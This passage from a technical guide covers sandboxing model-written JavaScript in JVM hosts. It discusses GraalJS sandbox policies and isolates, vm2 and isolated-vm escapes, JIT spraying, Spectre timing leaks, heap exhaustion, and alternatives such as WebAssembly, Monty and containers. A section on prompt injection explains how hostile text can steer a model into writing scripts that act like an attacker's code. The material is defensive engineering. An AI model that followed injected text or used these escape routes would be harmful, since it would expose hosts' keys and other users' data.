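The code around an engine can fail in the same way. isolated-vm, the library that vm2's closing notice recommended, gives guest code its own V8 heap inside the host's process. Researchers at the security company Endor Labs found that isolated-vm's C++ code for copying data between heaps checked a list of values, then read the list again without rechecking it. A script could change the values in between, corrupt the host's memory and escape, even though V8's separation of the heaps had not failed. isolated-vm 6.2.0 and 7.0.1 fix the flaw.

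A just-in-time (JIT) compiler can also help an attacker when it has no bugs. It produces machine code while the program runs, and it often copies numbers from a script into that code unchanged. According to GraalVM, an attacker can choose those numbers so that useful instructions appear in executable memory, a technique called JIT spraying. The attacker still needs a separate bug to make the processor jump to those instructions, but JIT spraying makes such a bug easier to exploit.

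### GraalVM's published vulnerabilities

Oracle's security updates for 2025 include several flaws in parts of GraalVM that matter to a sandbox:

| Flaw | Component | Severity | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30752 | Compiler | 3.7 | Partial denial of service |
| CVE-2025-50065 | Native Image | 3.7 | Partial denial of service |
| CVE-2025-61755 | Compiler | 3.7 | Unauthorised reading of some data |
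| CVE-2025-53057 | Security | 5.9 | Serious loss of integrity |

GraalVM's list of advisories includes the last of these, and GCVE (2025) and NVD's *CVE-2025-50065 Detail* describe two of the others. None of the four entries names GraalJS as the component. The flaws may still affect GraalJS, because the compiler processes hot guest code and GraalVM builds its isolates with Native Image. Oracle's brief descriptions don't show whether they do, because they give the component and the effect but not the kind of code that triggers the flaw.

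Oracle's notes on who is affected don't help much either. According to the note on CVE-2025-30752, as GCVE reproduces it, the vulnerability applies to Java deployments, typically clients, that load untrusted code and rely on the Java sandbox, but not to deployments, typically servers, that run only trusted code. A server that runs model-written JavaScript fits neither description, so a cautious embedder would install the update.

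The entry closest to JavaScript concerns the GraalVM Multilingual Engine, which runs JavaScript inside Oracle Database. Mondoo lists it with a score of 0.0 because nobody can exploit the flaw in that product. The score does not apply to other applications that contain the same code.

The four scores in the table are far below vm2's, but that doesn't mean GraalJS is the safer sandbox, because the vulnerability records differ in detail and don't include how many people looked for flaws. Current language models can also find vulnerabilities, so a short list of known flaws is less reassuring than it used to be.

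### Leaks through timing and speculative execution

A script may be able to learn a secret that it was never given. Processors save time by guessing which way a program will branch and executing instructions ahead of the decision. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it has copied into its cache, a small, fast memory, stays there. Cached data is faster to access, and Spectre-family attacks use that timing difference to work out what the discarded instructions read.

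The host's checks do not stop this, because each check is a branch. The processor can run past it and load the forbidden data before the refusal takes effect. The program's visible result is correct, and the host has nothing to log. The attack threatens only confidentiality, but in a shared process the readable memory could include access keys, session data and other users' documents.

The attacker needs to measure small differences in time and usually has to repeat the measurement many times. GraalVM's UNTRUSTED policy makes the timer and the memory accesses harder to exploit. Under this policy the clock advances in one-second steps, which an embedder can shorten to no less than 100 milliseconds. An ordinary context can run without GraalVM's protections against speculative execution attacks.

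A small statement limit probably makes such measurements harder, but it is a poor defence because an attacker could spread them over many calls if the secret stays in memory. GraalVM's guide describes the threat but reports no successful attack on GraalJS, so the practical risk to an ordinary host is uncertain. The threat matters most for a server that keeps valuable secrets in memory and runs strangers' code, and least for a desktop application whose user wrote every script.

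### Exhausting the shared heap and collector

vm2's maintainers state that the library does not prevent every form of resource exhaustion. They describe a script of about 100 bytes that can make the host allocate more than 100 MB in a single native operation, which V8's timeout cannot interrupt. Version 3.11.0 added an optional cap on such requests. GitLab's advisories later recorded two other functions that reached the same allocator without passing the cap.

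vm2's timeout had a similar gap. It applied to the call that started the script, but V8 could run some of the script's cleanup code after that call had returned. A long cleanup function could then block the host indefinitely. The maintainers' general advice is to set a memory limit on the whole process. This protects the machine and its other programs, but the host still dies when its process reaches the limit.

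When GraalJS shares a heap with the host application, a script can allocate memory in bursts that GraalVM's soft memory limit can miss. The script also shares the host's garbage collector, the part of the JVM that reclaims unused objects. A script can keep the collector constantly busy without holding much memory by creating objects and immediately discarding them. Many collectors pause all the application's threads for part of their work, which delays other users' requests. The collector also has its own threads, so a script can make the host use more processor time than GraalVM measures.

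Running out of memory can corrupt data as well as reduce availability. A host thread may get an `OutOfMemoryError` between two related changes, for instance after debiting one account and before crediting another. Database transactions protect against this, but objects in the host's memory are unprotected unless the developer wrote code to protect them.

### Java's Security Manager

Java had an in-process sandbox from version 1.0, the Security Manager, which was meant to let trusted and untrusted code run in one JVM with different permissions. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021) proposed deprecating it because it had not been the main protection for client-side Java for many years, developers had rarely used it on servers, and it took a lot of work to maintain. Java 17 deprecated it. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley) then proposed changing Java's specification so that developers could no longer enable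 it, and JDK 24 made that change.

These reasons concern how the Security Manager was used and the burden it imposed, rather than one decisive escape. GraalVM's documentation also criticizes its design, in which permission depended on which code was calling. Before a sensitive operation such as opening a file, Java had to inspect the stack of active method calls and confirm that every caller was allowed to perform it. The boundary between trusted and untrusted code therefore moved from call to call, and developers found it hard to write correct policies. GraalVM keeps the boundary in one place, between guest code and host code.

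GraalVM's other main advantage over the Security Manager is a separate runtime, but the comparison holds only for its two strictest policies, ISOLATED and UNTRUSTED:

| Property | Security Manager | GraalJS in the host's heap | GraalJS in an isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the restricted code | Java, the same as the host's | JavaScript | JavaScript |
| Place of the permission check | At each sensitive operation, across the call stack | Where guest code reaches host code | Where guest code reaches host code |
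| Heap, collector and compiler | Shared with the host | Shared with the host | Separate from the host's |
| Limits on processor time and memory | None | Available in some editions, and optional | Required |

An embedder who runs GraalJS in the host's heap gets the clearer boundary but has the same shared runtime as the Security Manager.

### How far the vm2 record applies to GraalJS

Most of vm2's escapes through promises and errors have no direct counterpart in GraalJS. A GraalJS script has its own built-in JavaScript objects, which link to other guest objects. The host's objects are Java objects, which the script can use only through host interop. If the embedder shares nothing and sets the host access policy to NONE, the script has no host object to start from. By contrast, an attacker could exploit CVE-2026-26956 in vm2 without any cooperation from the host.

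The difference shrinks when the host shares Java objects and exposes their public members in bulk. A script can then reach reflection through `getClass` on any such object. Exceptions need the same care as return values, because a script that catches an exception from a host method also receives a Java object. vm2's flaw with error causes depended on a host function that attached a powerful object to an error. A GraalJS embedder can avoid this by having exported methods throw exceptions that contain only a short message.

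Several of vm2's other mistakes have nothing to do with JavaScript, and some of them also appear in Java hosts:

| Mistake in vm2, according to GitLab | Counterpart in a GraalJS host |
|---|---|
| Permission for a module called `foo` also covered `foo2` | PVS-Studio's sample filter accepts `com.example.apitools` along with `com.example.api` |
| The path check ignored symbolic links, but the module loader followed them | Playground's file functions check only the text of a path |
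| A deny list omitted dangerous modules | Playground's deny list must name every dangerous class in five broad groups of packages |
| A module was read-only, but its functions still had the host's powers | A Java object's methods have the host's powers, whatever the script can change |
| The timeout did not cover all the code that the script could run | Playground's documented timeout interrupts a thread, which does not end a guest loop |

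The effect of the symbolic-link mistake depends on what the surrounding program does with files. In vm2, it let a script load code from outside the permitted folder and run it on the host. In Playground, the same mistake exposes files but does not execute them, because the file functions only read and write text.

An embedder can test for unguarded paths by looking for Java objects that a script can reach. The test reads the context's global variables, calls each helper function with ordinary arguments, and uses `Value.isHostObject()` to flag every Java object returned. In Playground, it would flag the jsoup `Document` that the HTML helper returns. The test can pass even when an unguarded path exists, because it examines only the values that its own calls produce.

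An escape from GraalJS is as serious as one from vm2, because both run sandboxed code in the host's process. Playground's desktop launcher encrypts tool secrets using the operating system's key store, then passes them to the JVM as environment variables at startup. The encryption protects the secrets if the disk is stolen, but code that escapes into the running JVM can read them in plain text.

### Accidents and injected instructions

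Spring AI Playground's maintainers call their sandbox "intentionally defense-in-depth rather than adversarial-grade" and explain that most of its features protect the tool author's own environment from accidents. They list three threats: runaway code, misuse by a tool's author, and outside callers. Guarding against accidents is a reasonable aim for someone writing and testing a small tool on a laptop. vm2's maintainers consider their library suitable in similar conditions, where the code comes from a relatively trusted source and there are other layers of protection.

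Prompt injection fits none of the three entries, so whether the sandbox is still adequate depends on what the injected text can influence.

If a person has reviewed the tool, injected text can influence only its arguments, so the attacker controls data but not code. An escape would then need a tool or helper that does something dangerous with that data, such as a tool that passes an argument to `eval`, or possibly the YAML helper if it still creates Java objects. Without such a weakness, the maintainers' aim of preventing accidents is still reasonable for escapes, but not for leaks that a combination of permitted calls can cause.

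If the model writes the script after reading hostile text, as it can with LangChain4j's tool, the attacker may influence every line. The model may treat an instruction in the text as part of its task, or copy a code sample from it. The engine receives the same script however the model came to write it, so the host has to withstand it as it would the attacker's own code.

Many real cases will fall between these two. A Playground user might ask a model to draft a tool, glance at the code, and click "Test & Publish". The Local Pass covers one sample input, and a script can behave differently with another. The tool then counts as user-written, although the user barely reviewed it. A host whose model reads outside material before writing code should treat the resulting scripts as untrusted unless someone who understands them has checked them line by line.

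## Moving the script behind a stronger boundary

Running a script in a separate heap, process or machine limits what it can reach if it escapes. GraalVM's sandbox policies offer a separate heap and, experimentally, a separate process. For further isolation, the embedder needs a container, a virtual machine or a different engine.

### The four sandbox policies

A sandbox policy fills in settings that the embedder leaves open and sets rules that the finished configuration must obey. If a setting breaks a rule, GraalVM refuses to create the context. Each policy in this table also includes the rules of those above it:

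| Policy | Code it suits | What GraalVM fills in | What the embedder must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTED (default) | Code as trustworthy as the host's own | Nothing | Nothing |
| CONSTRAINED | Trusted code that may have bugs | Empty standard input and the CONSTRAINED host access policy | A list of languages, and streams for output and errors |
| ISOLATED | Trusted code that may have security holes, such as a script that processes hostile input | A separate isolate and the ISOLATED host access policy | A hard heap cap and a limit on processor time |
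| UNTRUSTED | Code that an attacker may have written | Compiler defences, one-second timers and the UNTRUSTED host access policy | Limits on retained memory, syntax-tree depth, threads, output and errors |

GraalVM's documentation compares the UNTRUSTED case to a browser that runs JavaScript from an untrusted website. A host is in much the same position if its model writes code after reading hostile text. In the ISOLATED case, a trusted author wrote the script, and an attacker controls only the data the script reads.

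Besides the restrictions described earlier, CONSTRAINED stops guest code from shutting down the JVM or accessing the host's file system. It also allows only the languages, tools and options that GraalVM has approved for it. A context with no host access already follows most of these rules, so the main benefit is that they still apply after someone edits the code. If a colleague adds `allowHostAccess(HostAccess.ALL)`, for example, the context no longer builds.

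New GraalVM releases can add rules, so a previously valid configuration may fail after an upgrade. This is inconvenient but safer than `allowAllAccess(true)`, under which an upgrade can grant new privileges without any error.

GraalVM's validation has gaps. It accepts any custom file system the embedder supplies, even one that opens the host's real files. The published rules don't restrict the class filter, and no rule can check what an exported method does.

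### The host access presets

Each of the three stricter sandbox policies has a host access policy of the same name. The differences follow from the builder calls that GraalVM lists for each:

| Preset | Members a script can use | Java interfaces a script can implement | Guest objects expire after a host call |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSTRAINED | Those marked `@HostAccess.Export` | Those marked `@HostAccess.Implementable` | No |
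| ISOLATED | Those marked `@HostAccess.Export` | Those marked `@HostAccess.Implementable` | Yes |
| UNTRUSTED | Those marked `@HostAccess.Export` | None | Yes |

The default EXPLICIT policy is looser than all three because it also lets a script implement any Java interface marked as having a single method. An embedder can add individual members to a preset by starting from `HostAccess.newBuilder(HostAccess.UNTRUSTED)`. The rules forbid exposing public members in bulk but don't forbid approving them individually, so the three `BigDecimal` members from the earlier example should pass.

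Spring AI Playground would probably need more than a one-line change to adopt even CONSTRAINED. Its allow list of Java packages and the jsoup `Document` that its HTML helper returns both seem to depend on bulk access to public members. The HTML helper would first have to return a proxy tree, as the XML helper does, and tools that use Java classes would need approved members or new helper functions.

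### What CONSTRAINED leaves in the host's heap

Suppose the host keeps a database password in a Java string and runs a script under CONSTRAINED. No permitted operation returns the string, but it lies in the same heap as the script's own objects. A bug in the engine's compiler could therefore expose it. The stricter options move more of the guest away from it:

| | CONSTRAINED | ISOLATED and UNTRUSTED | Separate-process mode |
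|---|---|---|---|
| Script's objects | In the host's heap | In the isolate's heap | In another process |
| Garbage collector and compiler | Shared with the host | The isolate's own | In another process |
| Host's password | In the same heap | In another heap of the same process | In a different process |
| Script fills its heap | The host can run out of memory | The isolate runs out | The isolate runs out |
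| Guest engine crashes | The host can crash with it | The host can crash with it | The host keeps running |
| Exported host methods | Run in the host | Run in the host | Run in the host |

The last row shows a limit shared by all of these boundaries. If an exported method opens any path a script supplies, the script can read the host's files whether it runs in an isolate or in the host's heap.

### Running guest code in an isolate

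A GraalVM isolate is a second virtual machine instance, with its own heap, garbage collector and just-in-time compiler. GraalVM produces it with Native Image, its tool for compiling Java programs to machine code before they run. When a script calls an exported method, GraalVM passes the call from the isolate to the host and returns the result.

The isolate comes in a separate package. In the Community Edition, a Maven project adds a dependency on `js-isolate-community` from the `org.graalvm.polyglot` group, with its type set to `pom`. Oracle GraalVM uses `js-isolate` instead. GraalVM supports isolates on Linux with x86-64 or ARM64, on Macs with Apple silicon, and on 64-bit Windows.

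GraalVM (2026) added isolates, the two strictest policies and the resource limits to the Community Edition in version 25.1.3, released on 30 June. The current *Security Guide* still incorrectly lists sandboxing as unavailable in that edition. The 25.1 line is one of GraalVM's innovation releases, each of which replaces the one before. A Community host that depends on isolates must therefore keep upgrading to receive fixes, and cannot stay on the long-term version 25.0. Two months after 25.1.3, GraalVM (2026) had already reached version 25.3.4.1. Oracle GraalVM has had isolates since version 23.1, so its users can choose a long-term release.

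From version 25.1, GraalVM automatically uses the isolated form of a language when the ordinary form isn't installed. If an embedder installs only the isolate package, a context whose author forgot to set a policy would still run outside the host's heap, though without the policy's rules.

An isolate can also make scripts faster. On an ordinary OpenJDK 25, GraalJS only interprets scripts that run in the host's heap, but inside an isolate it can compile them to machine code. Long calculations should benefit most. A script that calls host functions thousands of times may gain less, because every call crosses between two virtual machines.

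### An annotated UNTRUSTED configuration

The ISOLATED configuration given earlier already sets every limit that UNTRUSTED requires, so only the policy and the input stream have to change:

```java
static Context newUntrustedContext(OutputStream out, OutputStream err) {
    return Context.newBuilder("js")                       // only JavaScript
            .sandbox(SandboxPolicy.UNTRUSTED)
            .in(InputStream.nullInputStream())            // nothing to read
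            .out(out)                                     // required
            .err(err)                                     // required
            .option("engine.MaxIsolateMemory", "256MB")   // hard cap
            .option("sandbox.MaxHeapMemory", "64MB")      // soft limit
            .option("sandbox.MaxCPUTime", "2s")           // required
            .option("sandbox.MaxASTDepth", "64")          // required
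            .option("sandbox.MaxThreads", "1")            // required
            .option("sandbox.MaxOutputStreamSize", "64KB")
            .option("sandbox.MaxErrorStreamSize", "64KB")
            .option("sandbox.MaxStatements", "5000000")   // optional
            .option("sandbox.MaxStackFrames", "500")      // optional
            .build();
}
```

Some settings don't appear in the code because the policy applies them. It starts the isolate, selects the UNTRUSTED host access policy, lowers the resolution of the script's clock and turns on the compiler defences by setting `engine.UntrustedCodeMitigation` to `software`. According to GraalVM's guide, the embedder should redirect standard input, but the reference page lists an empty stream as the default. Setting the stream explicitly is consistent with both.

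The guide's UNTRUSTED sample does not compile because of an extra semicolon after the error-stream limit.

### Hiding an attacker's constants

The UNTRUSTED policy turns on two defences against JIT spraying, the use of numbers in a script to plant instructions in memory. The first is constant blinding. In this example, the encryption is exclusive-or, an operation that combines two numbers bit by bit and that the same key reverses:

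1. A script contains the hexadecimal number `12345678`, which an ordinary compiler might copy unchanged into the machine code.
2. While compiling the script, GraalVM picks a random key, here `5A17C3E9`.
3. It encrypts the number with the key and writes the result, `48239591`, into the machine code.
4. When the code runs, it decrypts the value and calculates with the original number.

The script gets the right answer, but the attacker cannot predict the bytes in memory. According to GraalVM, it blinds values of four bytes or more, so smaller ones stay readable.

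*The Devil is in the Constants* (2015), a study of browser engines, estimated that blinding one- and two-byte constants as well would increase the number of instructions by up to 80%. It also showed how an attack could build and find useful instructions while a program ran, which defeated the randomisation schemes of the time. These results do not transfer directly to GraalVM, but they are a reason to treat blinding as an obstacle rather than a boundary.

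The second defence randomises where functions start. Operating systems already place compiled code at unpredictable addresses. GraalVM also precedes each function with a random number of trap instructions, which stop a program that executes them. An attacker who knows the code's rough location must still guess exactly where a function starts.

### Masking memory and slowing the clock

Masking is one of two more defences against Spectre-family attacks. It changes the address of a memory read so that the read goes to a harmless location even if the processor runs past the check that should have stopped it.

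For example, suppose the guest's heap has 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15, and a script tries to read slot 37. The program's bounds check will reject the read, but the processor may perform it before the check finishes. In binary, 37 is `100101`. The mask keeps only the last four digits, `0101`, which is 5, so the early read returns data from the guest's own heap.

GraalVM applies such masks in compiled guest code to keep reads within the isolate's heap. Where masking isn't suitable, it inserts a barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait instead of running ahead. On ARM64 processors, it uses only barriers.

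The developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, measured both barriers and masking. They chose masking because V8 ran two to three times slower on the Octane benchmark with barriers at every critical branch. The slowdown from the measures they adopted was negligible on a benchmark of typical web applications and as much as 15% on heavy computation, according to V8's *Untrusted code mitigations*. GraalVM's guide has no figures of its own. Because GraalVM uses only barriers on ARM64, an embedder should benchmark UNTRUSTED separately on ARM64 servers.

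Coarse timers make it harder to tell whether data came from the cache, because the times for cached and uncached reads differ by far less than a millisecond. With the default one-second clock and a two-second limit on processor time, the clock advances only two or three times during a script that never waits. The embedder can accidentally undo this protection by providing a helper function that returns the exact time. A helper that contacts an outside server may do the same.

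### A separate process

Masks and coarse timers are necessary because host and guest share an address space, the memory one process can address. Browser developers tried similar measures after Spectre became public. According to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, in January 2018 Chrome temporarily disabled a form of memory shared between threads and changed its timing functions. In a threat model last updated in 2021, Chromium reports that V8's specialists increasingly saw "no viable alternative" to separate processes for different websites as a systematic defence. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* conservatively estimates that this separation uses about 10% more memory, and more than that on many Android devices.

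Since version 25, GraalVM can also move the isolate into a process of its own. The embedder adds two lines to an ISOLATED or UNTRUSTED configuration:

```java
.allowExperimentalOptions(true)
.option("engine.IsolateMode", "external")
```

The host's Java code stays the same, and GraalVM passes calls between the two processes through local sockets. A script that can read all the memory of its own process still cannot read the host's, and a crash in the guest engine leaves the host running. However, the engine starts more slowly and each call between host and guest takes longer. The sample in GraalVM's guide omits the limit on processor time that ISOLATED requires, so it should fail validation until the embedder adds one.

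The mode is still experimental, and GraalVM warns against using experimental features in production. A separate process also doesn't automatically have fewer privileges than the host. It would normally run as the same operating-system user, so an escaped script might be unable to read the host's memory but still be able to open the user's files.

An embedder can solve both problems by writing a small worker application that contains GraalJS and little else. The worker runs in a container without access keys, private files or a network connection. The host sends it a script and the data the script needs, and receives a result. This approach needs no experimental option, but it takes more work because a helper such as `fetch` has to send a message to the host and wait for the reply.

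### One engine for each tenant

A tenant is a customer or user whose code and data the host must keep apart from everyone else's. GraalVM advises against sharing one engine between tenants, even though it would save compilation time. Only code from the same trust domain should share an engine, and all contexts on an engine must have the same sandbox policy.

Contexts that share an engine also share its isolate's heap, so a compiler bug can expose one tenant's objects to another. Masking doesn't help, because it keeps reads inside the isolate's heap, where both tenants' data lie. A host can enforce the separation when it looks up the engine:

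```java
Engine engine = engines.computeIfAbsent(
        tenantId, id -> newUntrustedEngine());
```

`newUntrustedEngine()` stands for a method that applies the UNTRUSTED policy to a new engine. With a cap of 256 MB each, 100 active tenants could use 25.6 GB, so the host should close engines that have been idle for a while.

On Linux machines whose processors support memory protection keys, `engine.MemoryProtection` adds hardware protection to each isolate's heap. GraalVM makes the heap accessible only while that isolate's code is running. This protects one tenant's heap from another's code, but it does not protect the host's heap.

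Even scripts in the same trust domain may contain private information, such as a customer's pricing formula. The host can keep the code of such scripts out of the shared cache by creating their sources with `cached(false)`.

### Limits of GraalVM's sandbox

GraalVM supports sandboxing only for the engine's default version of JavaScript. The guide lists this as ECMAScript 2022, which is probably out of date, since the release notes for 25.1 list ECMAScript 2026 as the default. Spring AI Playground enables Temporal, a date and time API from GraalJS's ECMAScript 2027 mode, so its scripts might need changes before they can run under a sandbox policy.

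Sandboxing does not work inside GraalVM's version of Node.js or with system properties that change how the virtual machine behaves. A flaw in the operating system or processor can also defeat an isolate, however carefully the embedder configures it, and GraalVM recommends external isolation for that risk.

### QuickJS, V8 isolates and Monty

LangChain's interpreter runs QuickJS inside WebAssembly, where, as Lovell explains, code cannot follow a pointer into the host's memory. An attacker who exploits a memory bug in QuickJS therefore controls only the WebAssembly memory and needs a second flaw, in the WebAssembly runtime, to reach the host. The two Wasmtime flaws described earlier show that such a flaw can exist. LangChain released its packages as experimental in June 2026. Their bindings are for Python, so a Java host would need its own integration.

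Cloudflare runs customers' code in V8 isolates, which resemble GraalVM isolates. Each has its own heap, garbage collector and built-in objects, so no reference leads from a guest object to a host object. Endor Labs' *Heaps of built-ins* makes this point when it contrasts isolates with vm2. Many isolates still share one process, so compiler bugs and timing attacks remain risks. For code that needs a whole computer, Cloudflare's *Security model* describes containers with VM-level isolation.

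Monty, from the Python software company Pydantic, is an interpreter for a subset of Python, rather than a general-purpose engine. It supports a small part of the standard library and no outside packages. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, the interpreter contains no operation that opens a file or a network connection. When a script tries to read a file, the interpreter pauses and passes the request to the host, which decides what to do. Scripts can read the clock and get random numbers by default, but the host can turn off both.

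Each Monty session runs in a worker process that starts with an empty environment, so the worker never holds the host's environment variables. But it does have the application's operating-system privileges, and a script that escaped would gain them. By default, Monty reuses each worker for 1,000 sessions, so an attacker who compromised one could spy on later users. Pydantic recommends a new worker for every session if callers don't trust one another. Pydantic's *Hack Monty* reports that a public bounty programme has already led to the disclosure of one vulnerability.

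Embedders can also run one sandbox inside another. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, ran Monty inside a WebAssembly sandbox, so a script would have to escape both.

### Start-up time and memory

Independent measurements of these options are scarce. Most of the figures below come from *Comparison to Alternatives* by Pydantic, which sells a commercial version of Monty but published its test script and methods. The tests ran Python on a fast laptop in September 2026, and most startup times for a new sandbox were measured only once. The comparison for V8 isolates comes from *V8*, a page of programming notes that describes no measurement.

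| Option | Boundary | Time to a new sandbox | Memory | Powers at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraalJS under UNTRUSTED | Isolate in the host's process | No published figure | Up to the embedder's cap | The JavaScript language |
| QuickJS in WebAssembly | WebAssembly memory in the host's process | No published figure | No published figure | The JavaScript language |
| Python in WebAssembly | WebAssembly memory in the host's process | 16 ms if compiled in advance, about 340 ms if not | 54 MB on disk | Python, without network connections or other programs |
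| V8 isolate | Separate heap in a shared process | About 100 times faster than a Node.js process | About a tenth of a Node.js process | JavaScript and whatever the host adds |
| Monty | Restricted interpreter in a worker process | 0.8 ms from a waiting pool | About 2 MB plus the script's limit | A subset of Python |
| Docker container | The operating-system kernel | 195 ms | Up to the embedder's cap | A file system, a shell and installed programs |
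| Remote service (Daytona) | The provider's machines | 1,500 ms | The provider's | A whole computer |

Remote sandbox services run code in containers or microVMs. Daytona advertises that it can create a sandbox in less than 90 milliseconds, but Pydantic could not reproduce that figure. Saving a paused microVM takes hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a paused Monty script.

Pydantic also timed ten commands in an existing sandbox, which took 0.4 milliseconds in Monty and 700 milliseconds in Docker. This comparison overstates the overhead of containers, because the Docker test started a new Python interpreter for each command and reran all the earlier ones. Keeping one Python process open in the container would avoid most of this work.

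A 195-millisecond delay is often acceptable for an agent, since a model may take several seconds to write the script. The delay matters more if the host starts a new sandbox for each of several hundred small scripts.

### Testing an environment with SandboxEval

A boundary protects little if its configuration leaves keys where the script can read them. For *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 Python tests to find such mistakes in Linux systems that run model-written code. They tried the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in containers with gVisor, a layer that handles many of a program's requests before they reach the machine's kernel.

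| Group | Tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the system, directories and files | 19 | Code could read most of it, including environment variables, but not sensors, other users or their processes |
| Changes to files and permissions | 17 | Code could write only in `/proc` and `/tmp` |
| External communication | 8 | Dyff denied all of it |
| Dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or shutting down the system | 7 | Dyff denied all of them |

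The most useful finding was that the environment variables included keys and network addresses, which led the team to review whether the container needed them. On a research laptop, by contrast, all attempts to communicate externally and to restart or shut down the machine succeeded.

Some of these results are indirect. To avoid damage, Rabin and colleagues checked whether code had permission to change a file rather than changing it, and used harmless substitutes for the dangerous operations. Their tests also check for access that the configuration already allows. None of the 51 descriptions calls for exploiting a flaw in the kernel or the sandbox, so a good result is not evidence that the sandbox would contain an attacker.

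JavaScript versions of these tests would reveal little inside a GraalJS context with no host access, because nearly all of them would fail for want of a function to call. Running the Python originals next to the JVM, in the same container and as the same user, is more useful because the results approximate what a script would find after escaping from the engine. On a desktop that runs Spring AI Playground outside a container, the results would probably resemble those from the laptop.

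### Choosing the weakest acceptable boundary

The choice of boundary depends on who controls the code and what an escaped script could reach. The table gives a starting point for each combination. It combines GraalVM's descriptions of its policies with a judgement about when isolation within one process is no longer enough. It assumes every context has time and memory limits.

| Source of the code | Host holds only test data | Host holds its owner's files or keys | Host holds other people's data |
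|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who understands the code reviewed every line | CONSTRAINED | CONSTRAINED | ISOLATED |
| A model wrote it from trusted material | CONSTRAINED | ISOLATED | ISOLATED |
| A model wrote it after reading outside material | UNTRUSTED | UNTRUSTED, in a worker container without keys | The same, with one person's data in each container |
| Strangers submitted it | UNTRUSTED, in a worker container | A microVM | A microVM for each tenant |

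Suppose a consultant writes small tools in Spring AI Playground on a laptop that holds client files and access keys. The CONSTRAINED policy is enough because the consultant has read every line. Playground appears to fall short of that policy by giving scripts bulk access to public members, but this matters little while the consultant is the only author. If the consultant lets a model draft tools from web pages and only skims the result, the code moves down two rows in the table and belongs in a container, which the maintainers also recommend for untrusted tools.

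Suppose an insurer's claims assistant uses a model to read policyholders' letters and spreadsheets, then write scripts that add up the amounts. Any letter could contain injected instructions, and the main server holds thousands of people's records. The host should start a worker container for each claim and give it that claim's documents, but no database password or network access. A script that escaped the engine could then reach only that claim's documents. Starting the container might add about a fifth of a second, much less than the time the model already spends reading.

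A shop platform might let merchants upload discount rules as JavaScript that runs at every checkout. The merchants are strangers to the platform and to one another, so each needs a separate microVM. Creating one at every checkout could be too slow, but the platform can keep one running for each active merchant. In Pydantic's test, a call to an existing Daytona sandbox took about 40 milliseconds. The platform can also limit what an escape would expose by sending each rule only the prices and quantities in the basket, without the customer's name or address. If merchants need only percentages and thresholds, a form with a few fields would remove the need to run their code.
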